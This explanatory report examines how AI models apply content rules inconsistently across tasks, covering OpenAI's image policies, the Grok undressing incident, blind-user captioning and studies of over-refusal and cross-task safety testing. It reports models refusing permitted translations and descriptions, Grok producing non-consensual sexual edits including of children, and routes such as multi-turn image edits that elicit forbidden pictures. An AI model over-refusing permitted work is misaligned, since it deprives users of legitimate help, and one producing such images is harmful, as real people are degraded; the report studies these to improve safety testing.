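The difference between a picture and a description is less clear when the subject is a real person. An explicit story that names a colleague and describes her office could humiliate her badly. A fake picture is usually worse, because people recognize her face immediately and may remember the image whenever they see her, but the story is still unacceptable. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "non-consensual intimate content" without limiting the ban to images. A model that declines to make the picture should normally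 decline to write the story too.

### Viewers who did not choose to look

People can stop reading about a killing after the first sentence, but once they glance at a picture of it, they have already seen it. Sound can also catch people unprepared, and OpenAI's Model Spec includes "erotic or violent visceral noises" in its rule on erotica and gore.

Suppose a museum wants a close-up of the dying soldiers for a poster at a bus stop. Children will pass it every morning, so a model has a good reason to suggest something less graphic. But if a novelist asks for the same picture in a private chat to help plan a chapter, the only person who sees it has chosen to. The novelist could forward it to someone who hasn't chosen to see it, but that small risk hardly justifies a refusal.

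A model can often draw a shooting from farther away or show the moment before it. In September 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with requests written to produce forbidden images. The larger of its two models turned 83.1% of the violent or gory requests into acceptable pictures. The system blocked another 16.3% and let violating images through for 0.64%. For sexual requests, it produced acceptable pictures only 10.4% of the time and blocked 89.1%.

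The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users get refusals. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6. The gap still makes sense, because a model can draw a battle without visible wounds, while removing the sex from a sexual picture may leave little of what the user asked for. Softening a picture is also more honest than softening a summary, because the user can see that the picture has no blood in it but may not be able to tell what a summary left out.

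The risk that a picture will shock people is a reason for a model to be more willing to caption it. A content moderator with 2,000 photographs of injuries to sort may prefer to read descriptions and open only the photographs whose descriptions are unclear. If the model refuses to caption them because they are graphic, the moderator has to look at them all.

### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures of identifiable people online without their consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove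 such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Act covers only visual depictions, so an explicit story about the same person falls outside it. An obvious cartoon also falls outside it, because nobody would take it for a photograph. Laws on harassment or defamation might still apply to either.

The Act punishes publishing a fake or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it. Since early 2026, England and Wales have also punished making one. Section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offense to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult unless the person consents or the creator reasonably believes that they do. The image must appear to be a photograph or film, or to include one, so this law doesn't cover written descriptions either.

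English law also distinguishes pictures from text when nobody's consent is at issue. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offense to possess certain "extreme" pornographic images, including realistic scenes of life-threatening violence. A written account of the same scene might be obscene, but the Obscene Publications Act 1959 is aimed at people who publish such material or hold it for gain rather than those who just own it.

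The law therefore gives a developer a good reason to refuse a fake naked photograph of a real woman in London while permitting an explicit story about an invented couple. But a developer couldn't use German law to explain why its model writes hateful leaflets but won't draw hateful posters, because the ban on incitement to hatred covers "content", which the Criminal Code defines to include writings, pictures and sound recordings.

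A developer also shouldn't assume that a picture is harmless because these laws don't cover it. The US definition of an intimate picture requires nudity or sexual activity. A realistic fake of a colleague in a bikini doesn't meet that definition, but she could object to it for nearly the same reasons she would object to a fake nude.

### Editing a photograph: Grok in early 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, many users of the social network X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that a picture and a few words were enough, even when the picture showed a child. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, she puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

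Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December, Computer Weekly reports. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those were of people who appeared to be women. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, so the 53% is not a count of victims. But it suggests that many of the edits left people in underwear or swimwear, which the US definition would not cover.

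Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). The *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* covers intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material and pornography that children could see. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, as The Media Leader reported, and so did the European Commission.

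By January 15, X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), the company promised to stop Grok from undressing real people in places where doing so is illegal. A limit like that follows the law but not the reason behind it, because a woman in London is just as exposed when a user in a country with no such law makes a fake of her.

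In February, Ofcom explained the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, so it applies more clearly to a picture that Grok posts publicly than to one a chatbot makes in private. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more rules or just better enforcement of existing ones.

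The users who made these requests already had the photographs, many of which were public, but having them didn't make it right for Grok to help. A clothed photograph doesn't show what the person looks like naked, so the model has to invent a body and attach it to a real face. OpenAI's transformation exception wouldn't cover this even if it extended to pictures, because it limits the output to material from the user's own input.

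The incremental harm is also large, and it falls on someone outside the conversation. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to appear naked in front of the people who can see it.

Requiring consent for every edit would go too far. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI told users not to edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this would require someone fixing the lighting in a wedding photograph to ask every guest in it. OpenAI's 2026 policies are narrower. They forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

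OpenAI required users of its video generator, Sora, to attest that the people in an uploaded photograph had consented. That is reasonable for a birthday video but too weak for a sexual edit, because the user can lie without consequence and the person in the photograph is harmed.

OpenAI went further in March 2025 and blocked all edits of realistic photographs of children. It adjusted its age-estimating program to count doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the program correctly classified 97% of the realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults. Some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own photographs, which is annoying but much less serious than what happened on X.

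### Describing pictures to blind users

A caption can't pass for a photograph, and it gives readers some warning of what is coming. For a blind user, it may also be the only way to find out what a picture shows.

In 2023, the app Be My Eyes was testing an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that describes photographs to blind and low-vision people. In July, The New York Times reported that one user, Jonathan Mosen, had stopped getting descriptions of people's faces. The app notified him that it had obscured the faces for privacy. Mosen was disappointed because he thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

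OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card for GPT-4 with vision that other testers also wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. It said it was working on a way to describe faces to these users without naming anyone.

Blind people also want to know about nudity. In 2020, Abigale Stangl, Meredith Ringel Morris and Danna Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about image descriptions, and the title of their paper includes the question "Is the Person Naked?" Their interviewees' preferences depended on where they had found the picture. A brief description might be enough on a news site, for example, but someone choosing whom to meet from a dating site needs to know more about the person.

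Complaints about hidden faces are better documented than complaints about hidden nudity or injuries, but a blind man may also want to check that a photograph is suitable before he sends it to his employer, or to know whether a cut on his leg looks infected. If the model describes a naked man on a sofa as "a man relaxing at home", the user may send the picture to his employer, so a caption softened without warning would again be worse than a refusal.

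The main argument against describing everything is the privacy of the person shown. If a blind user has a photo of a naked stranger, a description does tell them something about the stranger that they couldn't see for themselves. But a sighted user would learn the same thing by looking at the photo, so withholding the description protects the stranger's privacy only from blind people.

A useful standard is to tell blind users what a sighted stranger would see. That includes nudity, injuries, expressions and the name on a badge. It doesn't include a passer-by's name, because a sighted stranger wouldn't know it, and a model that named people from their faces would give every user a new way to track strangers. The standard works less well for friends, whom sighted people recognize without effort. An app could let users label photographs of people who consent, and recognize only those people.

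For the sexual picture, the model can say plainly that it shows a naked adult and what they are doing, but it doesn't have to write an erotic scene about them. If the user mentions that the person asked him to delete the picture, equal access is no longer a good argument for a detailed description, because a sighted user shouldn't be looking at it either. The argument is also weak for someone who wants captions for 40,000 naked pictures so he can search them by hair color and tattoos. He can already see the pictures, and the captions would mainly help him find particular people.

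### Instructions are usually more dangerous in words

A model should usually be stricter about describing a dangerous procedure than about drawing it. A picture of a laboratory bench may show flasks and tubing, but it leaves out the quantities, temperatures and order of steps, which text can easily include. A model could reasonably draw a poisoner's workshop for the cover of a crime novel while refusing to explain how the poison was made.

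That changes when the picture contains useful words. OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert checked the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough that they could help. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it to both what users enter and what the system produces.

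OpenAI tested the next version differently, by having the model answer biology and cybersecurity questions inside an image, with its reasoning written out next to the answer. Neither of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5 reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field, but the company kept the biological precautions.

An infographic full of steps is essentially a page of text, so a model should give the same answer to a request for either. Diagrams are harder to classify. For a mechanical device, a drawing with measurements may be more useful than several paragraphs of description.

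A caption can also identify dangerous material without reproducing it. If a user photographs a handwritten page of dangerous instructions and asks what it shows, the model can answer "notes on a chemical process" rather than include every line, which would be transcribing the page.

### How OpenAI's image rules compare with its text rules

OpenAI's Model Spec applies the same rule on erotica and gore to text, audio and images. The October 2025 version tells models not to produce erotica, extreme gore or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts, except in appropriate contexts such as science, history, news or art. OpenAI added that it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica and gore, while keeping "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

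Its other documents treat pictures and text differently in several ways.

| Content | Rule for text | Rule for images |
|---|---|---|
| Erotica | Only in suitable contexts, such as art or science | The Spec's rule is the same, but the 2025 image rules aim to prevent erotic images |
| Violence | No extreme gore outside suitable contexts | Generally allowed in fiction and art, with limits on photorealistic gore |
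| Hateful material | Allowed in critical or educational contexts | Hateful symbols allowed in critical, educational or neutral contexts |
| Dangerous instructions | No detailed steps for making weapons | Much the same, with a separate biological policy for images |
| Real people | No non-consensual intimate content | The same, with extra limits on realistic likenesses |

The stricter rule for erotic images makes sense when they show real people, but a painter who wants a nude study of an invented model could fairly ask why a novelist gets more freedom. OpenAI is even stricter with video. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the company tightened its video policies because of the added realism, motion and audio. This is reasonable because all three can make a fake more convincing or a violent scene more upsetting.

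Public figures get different treatment from everyone else. OpenAI's head of model behavior at the time wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for special protection, so it let public figures opt out of being depicted by joining a list. This leaves room for satire, but public figures who don't want to be depicted have to act. Opting out would be a poor rule for sexual images, where OpenAI's ban applies whether or not the person has joined the list.

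A model adds details when it draws, so checking only the request misses some bad pictures. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, a check of the written request would have caught 529 of the 685 images that broke the rules. A check of the finished picture would have caught another 129, or 19%. In the mode where the model reasons before drawing, 464 images broke the rules, and only the check of the finished picture would have caught 184 of them, or 40%.

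Some refusals to draw go beyond OpenAI's own rules. The chat model's extra refusals made the 2025 image generator more cautious overall, with a larger effect on requests for violent, abusive and hateful images. For those requests, they raised the share of results without a violation from 91.4% to 95.2%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that were not refused from 91.7% to 79.5%. A teacher who wanted to show her class a picture of Osman Agha's Austrian officers could easily have been refused.

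## How coherence can be measured, and what has been found

OpenAI's figures show how often its image system refused acceptable requests, but not whether it treated different tasks coherently. To find that out, a tester has to give a model the same content in several tasks and compare its answers with what a written policy requires.

### Crossing every content with every task

The simplest design is a grid with a row for each piece of content and a column for each task. The tester tries every combination that makes sense, leaving out ones like translating a picture with no words in it. Without the full grid, the tester can't easily separate the effect of the task from the effect of the content. For example, if a model translates a leaflet but refuses to summarize dangerous instructions, it may have refused because the instructions are more alarming than the leaflet.

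A serious test would use dozens of leaflets, because a single one might contain an odd word that sets off a refusal, as the blacksmith's workshop did in the memoir. It would also use several wordings of each instruction and include harmless texts of the same length, age and language. If a model can't translate an ordinary Ottoman letter, its failure to translate Osman Agha's memoir is weak evidence about its safety training.

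Each cell also needs repeated samples, because a system can refuse a request and then accept the same request a minute later, as Gemini did with some sentences of the memoir. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing each request on both of two tasks. With 20 samples per task, the measured refusal rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in four, purely by chance. With 100 samples per task, that happens less than one time in 100.

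*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to a model's extra training. Averages over many prompts can be steadier. When Li and colleagues collected new responses from 13 models to 138 prompts they had already used, the share of refusals with a given feature, such as an apology, changed by only about 3 percentage points on average.

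A tester should also run all the tasks within a few days of each other, because a system's refusals can change from month to month, as AI Watchman's repeated runs showed.

### Telling refusals from failures

When a historian asks for an English translation of one page of the memoir and doesn't get it, a tester should record whether the result was a full refusal, a partial refusal, a filter block or a plain failure, because a developer would fix each differently. In a plain failure, the model attempts the task but, for example, misreads the Ottoman Turkish and produces nonsense.

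Li and colleagues sort responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, which is a good starting point for measuring coherence. Of the responses they collected to 200 harmful prompts, 17% complied fully, 4% complied partly and 77% did not comply. Filters blocked the other 2%. Two people who independently sorted 100 responses into these categories agreed on every one, and a language model gave the same classification on 95. Li and colleagues had removed harmless rewriting requests from the prompts, so their figures can't show whether models treat transformations differently from new writing.

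Non-compliance in this scheme can still include plain failures, such as misunderstanding a request, because the user doesn't get what they wanted then either. A refusal can also look like help, since in 39% of the refusals the model gave the user some other information or content instead. If the historian asks for a translation and receives four paragraphs on Ottoman warfare, a judge who asks only whether the answer was useful might miss the refusal.

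Failures are especially common when a model works in a language it handles badly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. One experiment required answers in particular languages. Another model then sorted 200 Chinese or Hindi answers from four small models that had been classed as harmless. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the small model either gave the language as its reason for not answering or produced nothing usable, and the rest looked harmful on closer inspection.

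In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% of the small models' harmless answers were refusals. Among the larger and commercial models, refusals made up 70–91% of harmless answers in every language. No person checked how the answers were sorted, and some vague answers may have been deliberate caution. If those don't count as failures, the share of failures falls from 51.5% to 34.5%, which still leaves many that could be mistaken for good behavior.

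The same researchers also translated the requests themselves. In the small models, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The models refused about as often as in English, roughly a quarter of the time, but plain failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Measuring only harm would therefore make the models seem safer in these four languages, even though they did not refuse more often.

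A tester who counts only refusals can also record a useless answer as an improvement. In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from refusing harmless tasks by adjusting the models' internal activity. When they used a crude version of the method, one model answered a request for a sentiment label by repeating a single word over and over. They list this as a change from a refusal to a "direct answer", although they also note that the text is useless.

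The simplest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This works for many full refusals, but it would wrongly count a translated letter that begins with an apology. It also misses content that a model leaves out or softens without saying so, such as the slurs that GPT-4o-mini toned down.

### Raw gaps and unexplained gaps

Once a tester has refusal rates for each task, the obvious next step is to compare them, but a difference in refusals may be exactly what the policy requires. The following measure is an illustration of how to take the policy into account, not an established standard. Let r be the share of requests that a model refuses on a given task. Let p be the policy verdict, which is 1 if the policy calls for refusal and 0 if it calls for compliance. For any two tasks on the same content:

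raw gap = |r₁ − r₂|

unexplained gap = |(r₁ − r₂) − (p₁ − p₂)|

Suppose a policy lets a model translate and summarize the 1930s leaflet but not draw a new poster from it. The model refuses 90% of requests to translate it, 10% of requests to summarize it and 80% of requests to draw the poster. (These rates are invented.)

| Pair of tasks | Refusal rates | Policy verdicts | Raw gap | Unexplained gap |
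|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate and summarize | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Summarize and draw | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Translate and draw | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Translating and drawing have the smallest raw gap in refusal rates but the largest unexplained gap. The model refuses both about equally often, even though the policy calls for opposite answers. Someone who compared only refusal rates would flag translating and summarizing and miss the larger problem with translating and drawing.

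The formula compares the model's errors on two tasks. The error on a task is r − p, which is positive when the model refuses too much and negative when it refuses too little. Here the errors are +0.9 for translating, +0.1 for summarizing and −0.2 for drawing. The unexplained gap between two tasks is the absolute difference between their errors. It can be as large as 2, when the model always refuses one task that the policy allows and never refuses another that the policy forbids.

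A tester should publish the errors as well as the gaps between tasks, because equal errors cancel out. If a model wrongly refuses every request to translate or summarize the memoir, the unexplained gap between the two tasks is zero.

The same thing can happen when a tester averages over many texts. If a model refuses to translate the memoir but summarizes it, and does the reverse with the leaflet, its average refusal rates for the two tasks are identical. The tester should therefore calculate the gap for each text before averaging. This creates a smaller problem, because random variation alone usually produces a gap. With 20 samples per task and true refusal rates of 50%, the expected gap is about 0.13 even when the model treats the tasks identically. Comparing two batches of samples from the *same* task gives an estimate of how much of the gap is noise.

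The tester can calculate r with and without filter blocks to show how much of the gap comes from the filter. Plain failures should not count as refusals. If a small model gets 100 requests to translate the memoir, refuses 30, garbles 40 and translates 30, counting the garbled answers as refusals would give a refusal rate of 70% instead of 30%.

### When people dispute the verdict

The refusal rates come from testing, but the policy verdicts are judgments on which reasonable people will disagree. Suppose a stricter reviewer thinks a model should refuse to translate the leaflet. If only that verdict changes, the unexplained gap between translating and drawing falls from 1.1 to 0.1, and the gap between translating and summarizing falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The model now looks almost coherent, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

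Verdicts can conflict even within a single paper. Maskey and colleagues write that a model should always refuse jailbreak prompts (texts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules), whatever the task. But their dataset overview includes the same prompts among the texts a model should not refuse to translate.

Two reviewers can agree that a model is incoherent without agreeing on what it should do instead. If one wants it to do both tasks and the other wants it to refuse both, they disagree about which of its responses are errors but calculate the same gap, because p₁ − p₂ is zero for both reviewers.

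A tester can handle the remaining disputes by having several people apply the written policy before they see any results, then reporting the gap under each person's verdicts. This is better than averaging the verdicts, because if half the reviewers say "refuse" and half say "comply", an average of 0.5 would reward a model for refusing at random. The measure also fits badly where the right answer is partial, such as a summary of the dangerous instructions that leaves out the steps. In those cases, the tester also needs to check whether the model left out the right things.

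### Translation under two tests

Fu and colleagues used a design close to the grid in 2024. They built a set of 6,985 documents by getting two language models to answer harmful questions they would normally refuse. They then asked Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, to perform tasks on the documents such as summarizing them, translating them from English into Chinese, labeling their topic, or restoring the capital letters in a lower-case copy. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases.

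Overall, the models were least likely to process requests to translate. On 1,000 documents chosen to cover a wide range of topics, the smaller Llama 2 model processed 31.6% of the requests to summarize and 10.1% of the requests to translate. On the 1,000 most harmful documents, the figures were 17.4% and 2.3%. In a test on 100 documents, Google's Gemini processed 28 requests to summarize and 4 to translate.

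Gemini's answers fit badly with a policy of refusing translations more often than summaries, though such a policy could be justified because a translation keeps details that a summary can drop. If the policy forbids the translations and allows the summaries, Gemini correctly refused nearly all the translations but wrongly refused 72% of the summaries. The unexplained gap is then 0.76, compared with 0.24 if the policy allows both.

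*Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite order in one of the three models it tested. (A conference published the work in 2025 as *Multitask-Bench*.) The study used 205 harmful prompts, about 50 for each of four tasks, and counted every answered prompt as a safety failure. The table gives the share of prompts each model answered without a filter or extra training.

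| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | 12% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Translating | 91.8% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
| Classifying | 51.8% | 23.2% | 80.4% |

GPT-4o-mini translated almost everything, while Gemini refused most translations. The abstract reports that models answered 73–92% of harmful translation and classification prompts. This is true of some models and tasks, but Gemini was outside that range on both tasks.

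These numbers don't isolate the effect of the task, because each task had its own prompts. The researchers wrote prompts about malware and phishing for the coding test and took the others from collections of hateful statements and social stereotypes. A model might translate a stereotype and refuse to write malware because malware is more dangerous. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same documents for every task.

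OpenAI's moderation filter also changed which task GPT-4o-mini performed most often. When the filter checked both prompts and answers, the share of translation prompts the model answered fell from 91.8% to 28.6%, but the share of classification prompts fell only from 51.8% to 48.2%, which moved translation from first to a distant second. Without separate figures for the filter, a tester could easily have wrongly concluded that the model itself was cautious about translation.

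OpenAI's policy at the time was that models should never refuse to transform or analyze content supplied by the user. Under that policy, GPT-4o-mini should have answered both the translation and the classification prompts, provided they asked only for a translation or a label. It refused 8.2% of the translations and 48.2% of the classifications, a gap of 0.40 that the policy doesn't explain. Jan and colleagues would prefer the model to refuse both tasks, but that standard also treats the two tasks alike, so it leaves the same gap unexplained.

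### Opposite remedies for the same refusals

Maskey and colleagues take the opposite view of translation. Their 1,047 prompts combine harmless, alarming and harmful texts with five tasks: labeling sentiment, translating, rephrasing, decrypting coded text and answering questions from a supplied passage. As in Maskey's other paper on over-refusal, they count a refusal to translate a harmful text as an error and do not list rephrasing as a harmless task.

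The four model families tested behaved quite differently. Meta's Llama refused harmless tasks most often, particularly translation and sentiment labeling. Claude was cautious in its answers but rarely refused. GPT-4o refused only occasionally, mostly when translating into Hindi, Urdu or Nepali. It is hard to think of a policy that would allow a model to translate a text into French but not into Nepali, but before calling this incoherent, a tester would have to check that the model hadn't simply struggled with the language.

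Their remedy, called steering, adjusts a model's internal activity when it seems about to refuse a harmless task. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering cut refusals to translate from 46.7% to 8.9%. Across all the tasks, wrongful refusals fell from 48 of 270 test prompts to 13, with no loss on a general knowledge test. In one example, the model had declined to translate into Spanish a request to promote body shaming. With steering, it translated the request and added a note about the context.

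Jan and colleagues would count that translation as a failure, and they developed a remedy that makes models more likely to refuse. They assembled 2,020 safety examples covering all four of their tasks, partly from existing datasets and partly with the help of uncensored models, and mixed some of them into the models' extra training. After extra training on harmless translations alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered 91.8% of the harmful translation prompts. With the safety examples mixed in, it answered 6.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 98% to 35%.

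They also checked whether the models had become too cautious, and found that refusals of safe prompts mostly rose by 1–4 percentage points. But they took the safe prompts from the same sources as the harmless training data, so the translation test consisted of ordinary French and English sentences. A model could pass it and still refuse to translate Osman Agha's account of the killings. To measure how often this remedy causes needless refusals, a tester would need texts that are disturbing but fine to translate.

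One group trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse more translations of harmful text, while another steered it to refuse fewer. Each achieved its aim and reported the result as an improvement. A developer choosing between the two methods first has to decide which translations the model should refuse, and that will probably depend on the text. Steering is the better choice for a memoir, and the extra training is better for dangerous instructions.

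### Four ways to ask for the same picture

Most studies of task differences cover only text. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that can also handle pictures, using 6,802 items and seven types of task. They started from a description of a forbidden picture and wrote four ways to get it: asking for it directly, editing a harmless picture, combining two harmless pictures, or reaching it through four rounds of changes. In one example, the user supplies a picture of someone pointing a folded umbrella at a passenger and asks the model to replace the umbrella with a knife.

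All four requests lead to the same picture, so under the policy a model should refuse every one, and any difference in how it treats them is unexplained. The researchers also used a separate set of descriptions to write three kinds of request for forbidden text. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs for the two commercial systems.

| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a picture from a description | 26.4% | 44.0% |
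| Edit one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit a picture over four turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Answer a request shown as an image | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Answer a question about a picture | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 was most likely to produce a forbidden picture by combining two other pictures, and Gemini by editing over several turns. The differences between the four routes are moderate, at 8 to 10 percentage points, but they show that both systems block some routes less reliably than others. The edits may also have been harder to recognize as forbidden requests, because the researchers designed each part to look harmless. Failing to recognize a disguised request is a different mistake from recognizing it and granting it.

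Both systems produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that developers have worked harder on the safety of text. They may well be right, but their comparison can't establish it because the picture and text requests had different targets and partly different categories of harm. For Gemini, the pictures and text also came from different models.

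The source of the refusals also varied. Both systems refused picture requests only through outside blocks. For text requests, GPT-5 mostly declined in its own words, while Gemini's refusals came mainly from outside blocks.

Lee and colleagues suspect that some of the openly available models looked safe only because they often didn't understand the instructions. On average, these models produced fewer harmful pictures than the commercial systems when combining two pictures (27.6% against 39.2%), although the researchers found no sign that they ever refused. The clearest case is Show-o, which produced no harmful answers when the request came as an image of text. Its average risk score was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it answered every request harmlessly and refused none, probably because it couldn't read the text.

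### Whether the order of tasks follows a principle

The studies disagree about how well models guard translation, but they also measured different things.

| Study | Same texts for every task? | Refusing to translate a harmful text is | Translation compared with labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Evidence of safety | Llama 2 refused translation more |
| Jan and colleagues | No | Correct | GPT-4o-mini refused it less; Gemini and Llama 3.1 refused it more |
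| Maskey and colleagues | Partly | An error | Llama 3.1 refused it more |

The studies disagree less when the comparison is within one family of models. In all three, Llama models refused to translate text more often than they refused to label its sentiment or category. Gemini also refused most translations in both studies that tested it. GPT-4o-mini is the exception, so the model seems to matter more than the task.

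The size of the difference between tasks also depends on the choice of texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jan and colleagues found a difference of 51 percentage points between translation and classification, while Maskey and colleagues found a difference of only about 10 points between translation and sentiment labeling. Both differences are in the same direction, but nobody could use either figure to predict how often the model would refuse to translate a particular leaflet.

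Two developers could have good reasons for different policies, so a difference between models in which tasks they refuse most often doesn't prove that either model's order is arbitrary. Comparing tasks within one model gives better evidence. A model that refused tasks according to how much harmful material they put in the output would refuse a one-word label least and a complete copy most. Llama 2 did the opposite on two of Fu and colleagues' tasks. With the documents chosen for their range of topics, it restored the capital letters in 24.3% of cases, which means writing out the whole harmful text again, but named the topic in only 17.0%.

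Maskey and colleagues noticed something similar with coded text. Most of the models refused decryption requests less often than rephrasing requests. The researchers had expected similar rates, since both tasks produce a readable version of the original. If anything, decrypting deserves more caution, because the user may not have been able to read the text before. The exception was an old Qwen model, which refused 63% of the decryption requests. The researchers suggest it may have been reacting to particular words.

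A principled order should also survive training that has nothing to do with safety. Jan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 1,000 harmless samples of computer code. Before this training, the model answered 29.4% of the harmful translation prompts, far fewer than the classification prompts. Afterwards, it answered all of them, even though learning from harmless code does not weaken any reason for refusing them. After similar training on harmless code, Gemini 1.5 Flash still answered 14.3%, the same as before.

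## Why models treat tasks differently, and how training could change it

Llama 3.1 stopped refusing to translate harmful text after extra training on harmless computer code, so its refusals probably depended on patterns in its earlier training rather than on any reason for refusing. Several such patterns could make a model treat tasks differently even if nobody decided that it should.

### What the safety examples contain

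Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests paired with good answers. *Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) noted that defenses at the time concentrated on short malicious questions, and that it was unclear how well they worked when a user supplied a long harmful document. A model learns to translate and summarize mainly from other examples, which are meant to make it useful and rarely contain anything dangerous.

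Suppose every refusal in a model's training responds to a question such as how to build a weapon. At least two rules fit those examples equally well: refuse when someone wants help doing harm, or refuse when alarming words appear. A model that learned the first rule would translate the 1930s leaflet for a historian, while one that learned the second might refuse even to label it. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini translated nearly everything in one study while Llama models refused translations more often than labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the problem more generally, attributing poor decision boundaries to models having to infer the intended behavior from labeled examples.

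Newer safety data can have the same limitation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents a dataset of more than 4,000 harmful questions in each of 12 European languages. Each question comes with a refusal to imitate and a harmful answer to avoid. A model can learn from this data to refuse harmful questions in Latvian, but the data isn't designed to show which harmful texts it should translate into Latvian.

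### Filters that ignore the task

The filter in Microsoft's Azure AI service checks both the user's prompt and the model's output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each as safe, low, medium or high. The ratings depend partly on context. A slur quoted in a research paper rates low for hate, for instance, while propaganda calling for violence against a group rates high. But the scale has no criterion for what the user wants done with the text.

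Osman Agha's memoir is hard to place on this scale. The scale rates personal experiences of violence low, but it rates historical references to genocide medium, even when the writer doesn't endorse genocide. Some instructions for hurting people get the same medium rating, so a company that blocked everything at medium or above would block some historical sources along with those instructions.

Pictures are rated on a separate scale, and a drawing of the Austrian officers shooting their own soldiers could fit three levels. It could rate low as a death in a historical setting, medium as a gun in use against a target, or high as a "shooting event". A user might therefore get the paragraph but not the picture because of the level a classifier assigned.

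Even a filter that doesn't take the task into account can affect some tasks more than others, because it checks the model's output as well as the user's input. If a user asks for a sentiment label on a harmful text, the filter checks that text and then a single harmless word, whereas for a translation it checks the harmful material twice, in two languages. That would explain why OpenAI's filter blocked far more of GPT-4o-mini's translations than its classifications.

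The second check can also be more accurate than the first. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter in eight languages, including English and German but not Turkish, and warns that quality may vary in others. The filter could therefore let through a sentence of Ottoman Turkish, then block the model's translation of it.

### What refusals look like inside a Llama model

Maskey and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for differences between tasks. Each layer of the model represents a prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for harmful requests the model had refused, then subtracted the average for harmless requests it had answered. The result, called a direction, shows how the numbers differ when the model refuses.

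They then compared these directions across tasks, separately for refusals of harmful requests and for over-refusals. If refusals on different tasks had the same internal pattern, one shared direction would describe them all. The best single direction captured 79.7% of the set for harmful requests, but only 46.9% for over-refusals. Llama seems to refuse harmful requests in roughly the same way across tasks, while its over-refusals vary with the task.

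A second measurement supports the same conclusion. It scores how easily groups can be told apart on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means easier. Different tasks scored up to 0.45, while refused and answered requests within the same task scored at most 0.17. Inside the model, a wrongly refused translation therefore resembles other translations more than it resembles a refused request for a weapon.

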